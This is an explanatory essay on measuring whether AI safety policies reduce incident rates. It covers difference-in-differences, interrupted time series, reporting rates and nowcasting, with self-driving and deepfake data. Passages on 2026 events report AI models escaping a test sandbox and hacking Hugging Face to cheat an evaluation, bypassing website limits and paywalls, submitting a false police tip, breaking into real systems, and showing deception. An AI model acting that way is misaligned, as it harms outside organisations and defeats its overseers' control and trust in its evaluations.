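# Measuring whether a safety policy changed AI incident rates: difference-in-differences, synthetic control, regression discontinuity and the problem of pre-trends

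## What has to be estimated, and why a falling count is not enough

AI companies, and the governments that regulate them, adopt safety policies partly to reduce the number of harmful events AI systems cause. A developer may hold a model back until it passes certain tests, a platform may switch off a feature, or a state may pass a law. Whether the policy then reduced harm is a causal question, and nobody is likely to settle it with a randomised trial. Economists and epidemiologists use quasi-experimental methods for such questions. These rely on the policy having covered some developers, platforms or places but not others.

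An incident here is an event, recorded in a database or official register, in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. This is close to the founding definition of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares it with narrower definitions, including those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act, which cover only harm that has actually happened. The paper also leaves open whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. An analyst has to settle this before counting anything, because a rule that keeps one faulty model off the market could be counted as preventing a thousand incidents or just one.

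### The effect on the treated unit

The treated unit is the developer, platform or jurisdiction to which the policy applied. Take a developer that adopts a release-gating rule, meaning a rule that a model may not go out, or may go out only in part, until it passes set safety tests. For any month after that, two numbers are conceivable. Write Y(1) for the number of incidents the developer has in that month with the rule in force, and Y(0) for the number it would have had in the same month without the rule. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The effect of the rule in that month is

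Y(1) − Y(0)

and a negative value means that the rule prevented incidents.

Once the rule is in force, we can observe Y(1) but not the counterfactual Y(0), the outcome without the rule. Collecting more data about the same developer will not reveal it. All the methods estimate Y(0) from observable data, usually from a comparison group of units to which the policy did not apply.

Since monthly counts jump about, the usual target is an average over the months after the policy began. It goes by the name of the average effect on the treated, or ATT:

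ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | treated] = E[Y(1) | treated] − E[Y(0) | treated]

E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "among". The first term on the right comes directly from the incident record, but the second has to be estimated.

The ATT is the effect "on the treated", so it applies only to the developer that adopted the rule, under its own circumstances. A competitor might gain more or less from the same rule. A company whose models often fail safety tests, for example, has more to gain from a gate than one whose models nearly always pass. Even an exact estimate of the ATT could therefore be a poor guide to the effects of a law that imposed the gate on every developer.

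The value of Y(0) depends on whether "without the rule" means no safety tests at all or the looser tests the developer used before. The analyst also has to choose whether Y is a plain count or a rate per unit of exposure, the amount of use that could lead to harm. A gate that holds back a popular model reduces incidents partly by reducing use. A count includes that part of the effect, which is right for measuring whether fewer people came to harm. To measure whether the models themselves got safer, the analyst should use the rate, which divides it out.

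### An invented example

The figures below are invented. Developer A adopts a release-gating rule after 12 months of records. The comparison developers do not adopt one, and their figures are totals for the whole group.

| Average incidents per month (invented) | Year before the rule | Year after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10 | 12 |
| Comparison developers, together | 20 | 30 |

On the first row alone the rule looks like a failure, since A had 20% more incidents after adopting it. But the change in A's count has two parts:

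observed change = effect of the rule + change that would have happened anyway

The left side is 12 − 10 = 2. If A would have stayed at 10 incidents a month without the rule, then the rule added two a month. If A would have risen to 15, the rule prevented three a month, or 36 over the year, even though the count rose. The rule reduced incidents only if A would otherwise have had more than 12 a month, an increase of more than a fifth.

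The comparison developers' incidents grew by half, and the same growth would have taken A from 10 to 15. Many things could raise every developer's count at once, such as more users, models that do more without supervision, or more journalists looking for stories. It is therefore plausible that the rule helped. But this conclusion assumes that without the rule, A's incidents would have grown as the others' did (the parallel-trends assumption), and the four numbers in the table are not enough to confirm that. A's incidents may have been growing more slowly than its competitors' for years, for reasons unrelated to release gates.

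Another shortcut is to compare A with the other developers in the second year only. A had 12 incidents a month, they had 30, and the gap is 18. But A was already 10 below them before it had any rule, and one company ought to have fewer incidents than several companies together. In general,

E[Y(1) | treated] − E[Y(0) | untreated] = ATT + (E[Y(0) | treated] − E[Y(0) | untreated])

The bracket at the end is selection bias, the difference that would exist between the two groups even if nobody had adopted the policy. In a trial that assigned release rules by lottery, the bracket would be zero on average, which is why trials are convincing. Real developers choose their own rules. They often do so after something has gone wrong, and then the reason for the policy is related to the incidents the analyst wants to measure.

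The same arithmetic can make a rule appear harmful even when incidents fall. Suppose A's incidents had instead fallen from 10 a month to 8 while the comparison group's fell from 20 to 10. If A's incidents would also have halved without the rule, A would have had 5 a month, and the rule would seem to have added three. Counts can fall because users have moved to a rival product, because newer models make fewer mistakes, or because newspapers have lost interest in the subject, and a developer that had just adopted a safety policy could take credit for any of these.

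### Three ways to fill in the missing number

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the treated unit over the same period. Synthetic control weights untreated units so that their average matches the treated unit's path before the policy, then uses that average as the counterfactual afterwards. Regression discontinuity applies where a rule starts at a cutoff, such as a set amount of training compute. It compares cases just above the cutoff with cases just below it, because the two groups should otherwise be much alike.

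Each design uses a different stand-in for Y(0), and each fails under different conditions. All of them assume that the policy does not affect incidents in the untreated units, which is doubtful in an industry where a few companies watch one another closely and compete for the same users.

### Two policy changes of 2026

Two real decisions from the autumn of 2026 show how much has to be pinned down before any of these designs can start.

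The first is OpenAI's decision not to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October and expected to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool. Researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal story of 28 September. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (2026), the company held the model back because it showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond users' requests without checking with them.

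This looks like a release gate working as intended, but its effect is awkward to measure. The treated unit is clearly OpenAI, and Y(0) is the number of incidents OpenAI would have had if the model had come out in October. But 28 September is the date of a decision under a rule, and the rule must be older, because a model can't fall short of a standard that doesn't exist yet. An analyst needs the earlier date to estimate the effect of the rule, and can use 28 September only to estimate the effect of this one decision about one model.

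Accounts of the decision also differ. CNA wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, whereas Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, described a delay. Cancelling the release would prevent any incidents the model would have caused, but delaying it may only move them to later months. In that case, a study with a short window after September would find a benefit that would disappear over a longer window.

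OpenAI was also making other changes. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused frontier training (work on its most capable models) and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. If OpenAI's incidents fell at the end of 2026, the pause, the extra safety staff and the shelved model would all be possible causes, and they came within about six weeks of one another.

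Comparing OpenAI with its closest rival, Anthropic, does not help much. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes both companies as slowing some releases, pausing some training and offering models to selected partners first. If a rival adopts similar measures at about the same time, subtracting the rival's change removes part of the effect the analyst wants to estimate. The invented example assumed that the comparison developers did nothing, which is rarely true of real developers.

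The second decision is Anthropic's. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which the company published on 9 October 2026, sorts unintended actions by its Claude models into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get past limits in Claude's own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found to be minimal.

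According to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one such incident occurred on 18 July, when the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Its assignment was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. Estimating this policy's effect on one narrow outcome requires no statistics. A model with no live connection cannot send a form to a police department, so incidents of that kind during internal evaluations should drop to about zero while the restriction holds.

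The policy may not reduce incidents outside evaluations. The unintended actions had also occurred in internal use, which a restriction on evaluations does not cover. The policy could even do harm, because tests on the live web may reveal faults that tests on an imitation of it miss, and a fault that escapes testing can reach customers. Nothing in the published facts suggests that this has happened. "Incidents during evaluations" and "incidents caused by Claude" are therefore different outcomes, and the same policy could in principle lower one and raise the other.

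Incident counts also depend on how much companies disclose. Anthropic presents its account as part of an effort to publish such reports more often. If it does, the number of its publicly recorded incidents may rise while the actual number falls, and a simple count would make it look more dangerous than less open companies.

### How little direct evidence there is

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study that uses public incident data to estimate the effect of a frontier developer's release-gating rule (a frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models). A developer could have done such a study internally, with far better data than the public has. The lack of a published estimate is not evidence that release gates work or that they fail.

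There are many responses to AI incidents to study. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 entries from three public repositories of AI incidents, each represented by a single media article. They used a language model to identify what organisations and others reportedly did in response, and could classify 6,893 of the entries. They had to add four categories to an existing list of risk-reducing measures: corrective and restrictive actions, legal and regulatory enforcement, financial and market controls, and avoidance and denial. About four in five of the classified entries contained at least one response of these added types.

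The dataset does not measure results. Popchanovska and colleagues state that they record which responses the media reported, without checking that anybody carried them out, and they leave the question of effectiveness to future work. To estimate an ATT from their records, a researcher would have to establish that the policy took effect and when, find similar developers that did not adopt it, and count incidents in the same way at adopters and non-adopters before and after that date.

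That last requirement may be the hardest to meet at present. Subtracting one developer's count from another's works only if both counts measure the same thing, but Sidhu and colleagues find no standard requirements for monitoring or reporting AI incidents. They warn that the inconsistencies limit how representative and accurate any analysis of the data can be.

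## What a public incident count measures

Even if every developer followed the same reporting rules, the number of recorded incidents would depend on more than how safe the systems are. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) list the same three influences: how much people use the systems, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm people report.

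### Three factors in one number

For one developer over one period, write

N = E × h × r

The number of recorded incidents is N = E × h × r. E is exposure, such as miles driven or conversations held, h is the number of real incidents per unit of exposure, and r is the reporting rate, the share of real incidents that enter the data. Developers adopt safety policies mainly to lower h, but the public sees only N.

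Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log N = log E + log h + log r

A change in log N is the sum of the changes in the three terms, so an analyst who has only N cannot tell which of them changed. If the count doubles, use may have doubled, the systems may have become twice as dangerous, or the share of incidents that reach the press may have doubled. The count would also double if all three grew by about 26%.

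Suppose a developer has 1,000 real incidents a year and 25% of them are reported, so the recorded count is 250. It then adopts a safety policy that cuts incidents per use by 30% and also requires the developer to disclose incidents, which raises the reporting rate to 40%. If use stays the same, there are now 700 real incidents and 280 recorded ones, so the recorded count has risen by 12% (0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12). At that reporting rate, the recorded count would fall only if the policy cut incidents per use by more than 37.5%.

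Some comparisons still work when the reporting rate is unknown. If a developer's reporting rate is 25% both before and after the policy, it cancels in the ratio of the later count to the earlier one. Dividing by the same ratio for a comparison developer also cancels changes in reporting that the two developers share. For example, if newspapers start covering AI twice as closely and the reporting rate doubles for both developers, the doubling cancels. The two reporting rates can differ, as long as they change by the same factor. Subtracting raw counts does not cancel the doubling, because it adds more incidents to a large developer's count than to a small one's.

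A change in reporting caused by the policy itself never cancels out. In the example, the factor of 1.6 applies only to the treated developer, so it stays in the result and looks like extra harm. A change in reporting can also make a policy look as if it reduced harm. In the previous section, the invented developer A's count grew by a factor of 1.2 while its competitors' grew by 1.5, and 1.2/1.5 = 0.8 looks like a 20% reduction in harm. A would show the same 0.8 if its rule had done nothing for safety but had made its staff a fifth less likely to talk about failures.

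In some industries, r can be measured directly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Nobody appears to have a comparable figure for AI incidents in general.

### From an event to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters between an incident and a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system played a part, record it, and get that record to somebody who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. The reporting rate is the product of the shares that pass each filter, so if 80% of incidents pass each of the six, only 26% reach the database.

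Some harms are more likely to pass the filters than others. A chatbot that produces something shocking in English for an American consumer has a good chance of being counted, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never be, because no single victim has the means to pursue it.

Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit news articles, legal filings and other material, mostly because they happened to read about an incident, and human editors sort the submissions into discrete events. Mengesha and colleagues found in 2026 that the database held 1,460 incidents and that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. The count could therefore fall if a handful of those contributors lost interest.

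The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor takes clusters of related articles from a news platform and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated material. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Articles about the same event may become separate entries if they appear more than four days apart, and the monitor sometimes includes general stories about a trend as well as single events.

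These choices can affect the count more than any plausible policy effect. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm or suicidal thoughts among US users. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only 1 and 3 after they removed duplicates and general stories. The AI Incident Database had 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but some of the 2025 entries summarised many cases. A language model's estimate of the harms described in the entries was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Depending on the database and counting rule, incidents therefore grew by a factor of 3, 6, nearly 10, or at least 5,000.

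Public databases also contain few of the incidents that companies detect themselves. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used automated text analysis to classify 480 cases from the AI Incident Database, after removing misuse, scams and some other categories. Internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits had revealed the rest. Mumtaz and colleagues think the database probably under-represents incidents that companies detect and resolve before outsiders hear of them. A policy that improves internal monitoring could therefore reduce the public count both by preventing incidents and by keeping more of them private.

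### Self-driving cars in two records

California offers a rare chance to check a media-based count against a compulsory one. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions*, a company testing self-driving cars on public roads had ten days to report any collision that damaged property or injured or killed someone. Companies also had to report the miles their cars drove. Abraham and colleagues treat the resulting Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) record as the closest available to the truth.

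The sample from the AI Incident Database contains 75 self-driving incidents, described in 565 reports, between July 2014 and February 2025. The monthly counts are very low. Of the 128 months, 57% had no incident and none had more than four, while the DMV record reached 22 collisions in a month.

Abraham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.123 between the two monthly series, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. They report 85 shared months, but the dates they give for the overlap, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74, so either the count or the dates are wrong. Late news coverage does not seem to be the main reason for the weak correlation. When they shifted one series against the other by up to six months in either direction, the highest correlation was 0.199, at a lag of two months, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

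They also sorted the months into six phases, borrowed from the way epidemiologists describe an outbreak, using the level and recent trend of each series. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, where chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, comes out at

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

This is a poor result for evaluating policy with media-based counts, but part of it comes from the set-up. One of the six phases means "no incidents". The AI Incident Database had 46 such months and the DMV record had none, so the two could not have agreed in more than half of the months. They also differ in scope, because the database includes incidents outside California and incidents with Teslas under human supervision, neither of which belongs in the state's testing record.

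The rarity of incidents would also keep the correlation low by itself. Abraham and colleagues report a mean of 0.62 incidents a month in the database series and a variance of 0.75. Random scatter around a constant rate would give a variance equal to the mean, so scatter could account for 0.62 of the 0.75. By this rough estimate, even a series that followed the true rate perfectly on average would have a correlation with it of only about 0.4. The observed correlation of 0.123 is well below that. A denser media record might do better, but at less than one incident a month, any method would have little data to use.

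Mandatory records have their own weakness, because governments change the reporting rules. California changed its rules on 28 April 2026, in what a background paper from the California State Assembly (2026) calls the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), collision reports must now follow a federal order, with a report after five days, updates and monthly reports. The federal order, as Mengesha and colleagues describe it, applies to crashes with specified kinds of damage or injury, whereas the old state rule covered any damage, so minor scrapes may no longer be counted. A study that spans April 2026 would have to separate the effect of the new definition from any real change in crashes. However, the new rules also require monthly mileage reports, which should make rates easier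 to calculate.

### The Cruise suspension

In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, then one of the two main operators in California, hit a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet. Cruise suspended its operations that month. Its collisions in the DMV record fell from between six and eight a month to near zero, and a break-detection algorithm found a break in the series within three months of the suspension.

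The media-based series moved in the opposite direction. Abraham and colleagues found that its average was 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, and they attribute the rise to a surge of press coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that recorded incidents really increased. But an analyst with only this series would have had no sign that one of the largest operators had stopped having collisions.

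The three factors explain why both records can be accurate. Cruise's collisions fell because its cars were no longer driving, which reduced E. The mandatory record correctly shows that fall, but it can't show whether Cruise's cars had become safer per mile, because h is undefined when no miles are driven. The media series covered the whole industry. Other companies kept driving, and the accident drew attention to all of them, which could raise r.

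### Late reports

On average, 170 days passed between a self-driving incident and its report, but a long tail of late reports raises that average. Abraham and colleagues fitted a curve to the delays, and the curve's median is only about 17 days. Taken at face value, it implies that about 59% of incidents are reported within 30 days and about 82% within 180 days, while others take years.

Because some reports arrive late, anyone who evaluates a policy soon after it starts will see a fall in incidents that the policy did not cause. Even if the true rate is steady, data downloaded today will undercount incidents from a month ago by about 40%, while counts from before the policy will be more complete. Public-health agencies correct for this by nowcasting, which scales up recent counts to allow for reports still expected. If six incidents are recorded for a month and 60% of its reports have arrived,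 the corrected count would be ten.

Nowcasting works only if reporting delays stay the same. A law with a 15-day reporting deadline would shorten them, and the old correction would then inflate the counts for the months after the law. Delays also differ between kinds of harm, so a comparison between a maker of image generators and a maker of self-driving cars would need a separate correction for each. For deepfake incidents since 2021, Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day and a mean of 17 days.

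The choice of date can reverse a trend. In one model by Abraham and colleagues, self-driving incidents increased over time when dated by the day they happened, but decreased when dated by the day they were reported. A policy study should use the date of the event, or it will count some harms that happened before the policy, but were reported later, as coming after it.

### Dividing by exposure

If E is known, dividing the count by it removes one of the three factors. Mengesha and colleagues built a procedure around this step. The analyst first writes a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, with a confidence rating based on the evidence, and uses the two trends to classify the risk. For example, a risk is "escalating" if harm per use rises while use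 holds steady or grows, and "mitigating" if harm per use falls but use grows. If the evidence is insufficient, the analyst labels the risk "unclassifiable".

Two of their cases show how much the division can change.

| Estimates for the United States | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving crashes in the federal record | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Self-driving miles | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
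| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | × 0.58 |
| Chatbot conversations in which users seek support about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Those in which the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share that go wrong | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

In both cases harm rose while harm per use fell by more than 40%. The result for cars is more reliable because the crash counts come from a mandatory federal record. Its weakness is the 2025 mileage, which Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated from figures published by Waymo, the largest operator, and the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone would put the 2025 rate at roughly 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles, both below the 2024 rate.

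The chatbot result depends much more on assumptions. OpenAI had published the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations show signs of suicidal planning (0.15%) and its own assessment of how often successive models respond badly to difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues applied both figures to every chatbot in the country. The improvement in the last row therefore comes from OpenAI's assessment of its own models, extended to competitors that may not have improved. In their simulation, the probability of "mitigating" is 59%, compared with 91% for cars.

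For many harms, nobody counts how often the AI tools involved are used. Abraham and colleagues measured exposure to deepfakes with an index based on the number of users who had starred eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with older stars counting for less. Between February and September 2025, recorded deepfake incidents ran at 13.2 a month, the highest level in the data. But the index had risen so much that the adjusted risk, incidents relative to the index, was close to its historical average. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or the index had merely grown faster than the incident count.

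Even with a good denominator, the result depends on r, because incidents per mile equals h × r. Mengesha and colleagues point out that stable biases cancel in a comparison of two periods if the measurement method stays fixed. As before, this cancellation fails when a policy changes reporting. Their procedure also does not estimate a counterfactual.

### What companies must report, and who can read it

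Mandatory reporting could in principle hold r steady, or at least make it known. The EU AI Act creates two such duties. Providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category for sensitive uses, must report serious incidents to national authorities, and deployers have duties too. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must report to the EU's AI Office. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish these reports.

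The Act's duties for high-risk systems will also take longer to produce any data. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Mengesha and colleagues, these are limited to harms on a catastrophic scale, security breaches and loss of control over a model. The reporting section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, but they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also submit reports.

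The public cannot read these reports. The section exempts them from California's public records law and requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The state's register of official reports lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027, under the entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Outsiders will not be able to use the summary to compare developers, because an anonymised total combines those that adopted a policy with those that did not. The state could make that comparison using the original reports.

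AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois alongside California as states whose frontier-AI laws include incident reporting. New York's law takes effect in 2027. The number of reported incidents could well rise as these laws take effect, regardless of whether the number of real incidents does. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of California's remaining tasks.

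### The intrusions of 2026

A case from July 2026 shows how much a count of incidents can depend on who looks for them. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an intruder had got into its systems. Its chief executive suspected a major AI lab, but the company learned only the following week that OpenAI was responsible (Outlook Business, *OpenAI's AI models escaped a safety test and hacked Hugging Face*). On 21 July OpenAI said that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*).

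For several days, then, the break-in was publicly known, but nobody outside OpenAI could firmly classify it as an AI incident. It had been detected but not yet attributed. The number of known victims then grew. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that by the end of July, OpenAI had found that the models had reached more outside organisations than it first reported.

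Other developers then disclosed incidents too. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar intrusion by one of its models, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had done the same. The order of events suggests that OpenAI's announcement led its competitors to search their own records, or made it easier for them to admit what they already knew. Timing cannot prove this, and more capable models may also have made such break-ins more common. Either way, the number of announcements between July and September doesn't measure how many break-ins happened in those months.

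If a policy study dated incidents by when they were announced, any safety rule adopted in July 2026 would seem to have increased them. Dating incidents by when they happened would move some to earlier months, but only for developers that checked for past incidents. A company that never searched its logs would have no recorded incidents for the whole period, which would make it a misleading comparison group.

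The mandatory system would not have filled the gap. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced on 23 July, cites the break-in as an example of the danger. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require reports only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began in a test.

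## Before-and-after comparisons of one developer or platform

An analyst who compares a developer only with its own past never has to match the records of two companies that look for incidents in different ways. The simplest such design subtracts one average from another:

estimate = average of Y after the policy − average of Y before it

The earlier average stands in for Y(0), which is right only if the count would otherwise have stayed where it was.

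### Extending the earlier trend

An interrupted time series relaxes this assumption a little. It lets the count have a trend before the policy and assumes that the trend would have continued. The usual regression is

Y_t = β0 + β1·t + β2·D_t + β3·D_t·(t − T) + ε_t

Here t numbers the months, T is the first month of the policy, and D_t is 0 before T and 1 from T onwards. β0 and β1 are the level and slope of the earlier trend, β2 is the jump when the policy starts, β3 is the change in slope afterwards, and ε_t is the error term. The counterfactual is the earlier trend continued past T, β0 + β1·t, so the estimated effect k months after the start is β2 + β3·k.

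Suppose a developer's monthly incident count rises by 0.5 each month, from 4.5 in the first month to 10 in the twelfth. The developer then adopts a safety policy, and the count stays at 10 for a year. The average before the policy is 7.25, so the simple comparison gives an increase of 2.75 incidents a month. If the old trend had continued, the count would have averaged 13.25 over the second year, so the interrupted time series gives a reduction of 3.25. The two estimates use the same data and differ only because they make different assumptions about Y(0).

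Analysts often model the logarithm of the expected incident count and add the logarithm of exposure, which turns the coefficients into percentage changes in the rate per use. They also have to account for correlation between neighbouring months. Otherwise the regression treats 24 months as 24 independent pieces of evidence and makes the effect look more certain than it is.

Researchers have used this design on AI products, though for outcomes other than harm. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) compared daily sentiment and topics in r/MyBoyfriendisAI, a Reddit community about relationships with chatbots, before and after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its model separates an immediate jump from a change in trend.

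A gradual launch is harder to date. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) examines a writing feature that the platform first tried in A/B tests with only some users. The researchers placed the break at the start of the tests and expected a change in slope, because access might have spread gradually. They found one in the length and style of petitions, which agreed with their difference-in-differences and synthetic control estimates. A release-gating rule would probably also show up as a change in slope, because it applies to new models while older ones continue to cause incidents until users leave them.

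### Policies that follow a spike

Developers rarely choose the date of a safety policy at random. In one record that Popchanovska and colleagues describe, OpenAI said it was working on stronger protections for teenagers after the death of a 16-year-old and a lawsuit. In another, it announced that ChatGPT would remind users to take breaks, which the news article presented as a response to broad criticism of how the chatbot treated people in distress. If companies act when incident rates are unusually high, the rates will tend to fall afterwards whatever the companies do, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

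A developer whose incidents vary around a steady average of 10 a month may adopt a policy after a month with 16. The expected count for the next month is 10 even if the policy has no effect, so a comparison of the two months would show a fall of 38%. Using the previous year's average as the baseline reduces this error. Eleven months at 10 and one at 16 average 10.5, so the spurious fall shrinks to half an incident a month.

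The interrupted time series does much worse here than the simple comparison. A spike in the last month before the policy tilts the fitted line upwards, and the regression extends that tilt past the policy date. In this example the line would project an average of 13.3 incidents a month for the following year. If the count went back to 10, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 3.3 a month, more than six times the error of the simple comparison.

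Self-driving incidents can fall quickly after a spike. Abraham and colleagues fitted a forecasting model to the monthly series from the AI Incident Database, in which only about 5% of an unexpected rise carries over into the forecast for later months. February 2025 had four incidents after correction for late reports, and the model's forecast for each of the next twelve months was 0.8. A company that adopted a safety rule on 1 March 2025 could therefore have expected monthly incidents to fall by 80% even if the rule had no effect.

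An analyst can leave the months just before the policy out of the baseline, or use a pre-policy record long enough that one spike barely changes it. The analyst can also check earlier spikes of similar size that drew no response. If incidents fell just as fast after those, there is little reason to credit the policy for the decline.

### Seventeen events in self-driving

Abraham and colleagues also ran the simple comparison on real events. They chose 17 for self-driving cars: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. They used a t-test to compare average standardised risk (each month's figure, in standard deviations from the mean) in the six months before and after each event. They then corrected for false discoveries, since running 17 tests can produce low p-values by chance. After the correction, none of the events showed a significant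 change in risk.

The directions of the changes also look close to random. Of the eight events that should have reduced risk, three came before a fall, four before a rise, and one before no clear change. Federal guidance on automated vehicles in September 2016 preceded a fall of 1.17 standard deviations, and its successor a year later preceded a rise of 1.97. It seems implausible that the first document made the roads safer and the second made them more dangerous.

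Abraham and colleagues consider the lack of significant results informative. They suggest that companies respond to fatal crashes so quickly that the six months afterwards include both the shock and the response. Uber's case fits this explanation, as the company suspended testing within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The crash and the suspension have the same estimate, a fall of 0.68, because monthly data cannot separate them.

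But the test was also unlikely to detect a policy that worked. The series has a mean of 0.62 incidents a month and a variance of 0.75. If a policy prevented every incident for six months after six typical months, the average would fall by 0.62, with a standard error of roughly √(0.75/6) = 0.35. That gives a t-statistic of about 1.75, but a t-test with six months on each side needs about 2.2 for significance, even before the correction for 17 tests. With so few incidents, a null result is almost no evidence about whether the policies worked.

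### TikTok's policy and the deepfake count

The deepfake tests did produce significant results. Abraham and colleagues examined 22 laws, platform policies, technical standards and international agreements, with windows of three months on each side. The outcome is a measure of excess risk, the logarithm of recorded incidents divided by the number that a regression predicts. The prediction depends on time, on an index of deepfake tools on GitHub, and on how often people search Google for "deepfake". These are six of the results, in standard deviations:

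| Event | Date | Before | After | Change | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas law on election deepfakes | Sept 2019 | −0.54 | −1.08 | −0.54 | 0.305 |
| Facebook's deepfake detection challenge | Dec 2019 | −1.42 | +0.35 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| California's AB 730 takes effect | Jan 2020 | −1.08 | +0.01 | +1.09 | 0.146 |
| TikTok policy update | Aug 2020 | +0.05 | −1.73 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | −0.41 | +0.03 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
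| EU AI Act enters into force | Aug 2024 | −0.43 | −0.14 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude from the TikTok result that early action by a platform "did work", and that broad international frameworks failed because they could not reach anonymous users. The data give this theory very little support, though it is plausible because a platform, unlike a declaration, can remove a video.

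The outcome covers every deepfake incident in the database, wherever it happened, but TikTok's policy could directly affect only those on TikTok. Abraham and colleagues had no separate series for TikTok and no comparison series for other platforms, so they could not check whether incidents fell more on TikTok than elsewhere.

The database also recorded very few deepfake incidents in this period, about 0.3 a month, or roughly one in each three-month window. At that rate, about three in four months have none. The excess-risk formula takes the logarithm of the month's count, which is undefined at zero, so a month with no incidents needs a substitute value. Among months given the same substitute value, the measure changes only when the prediction changes.

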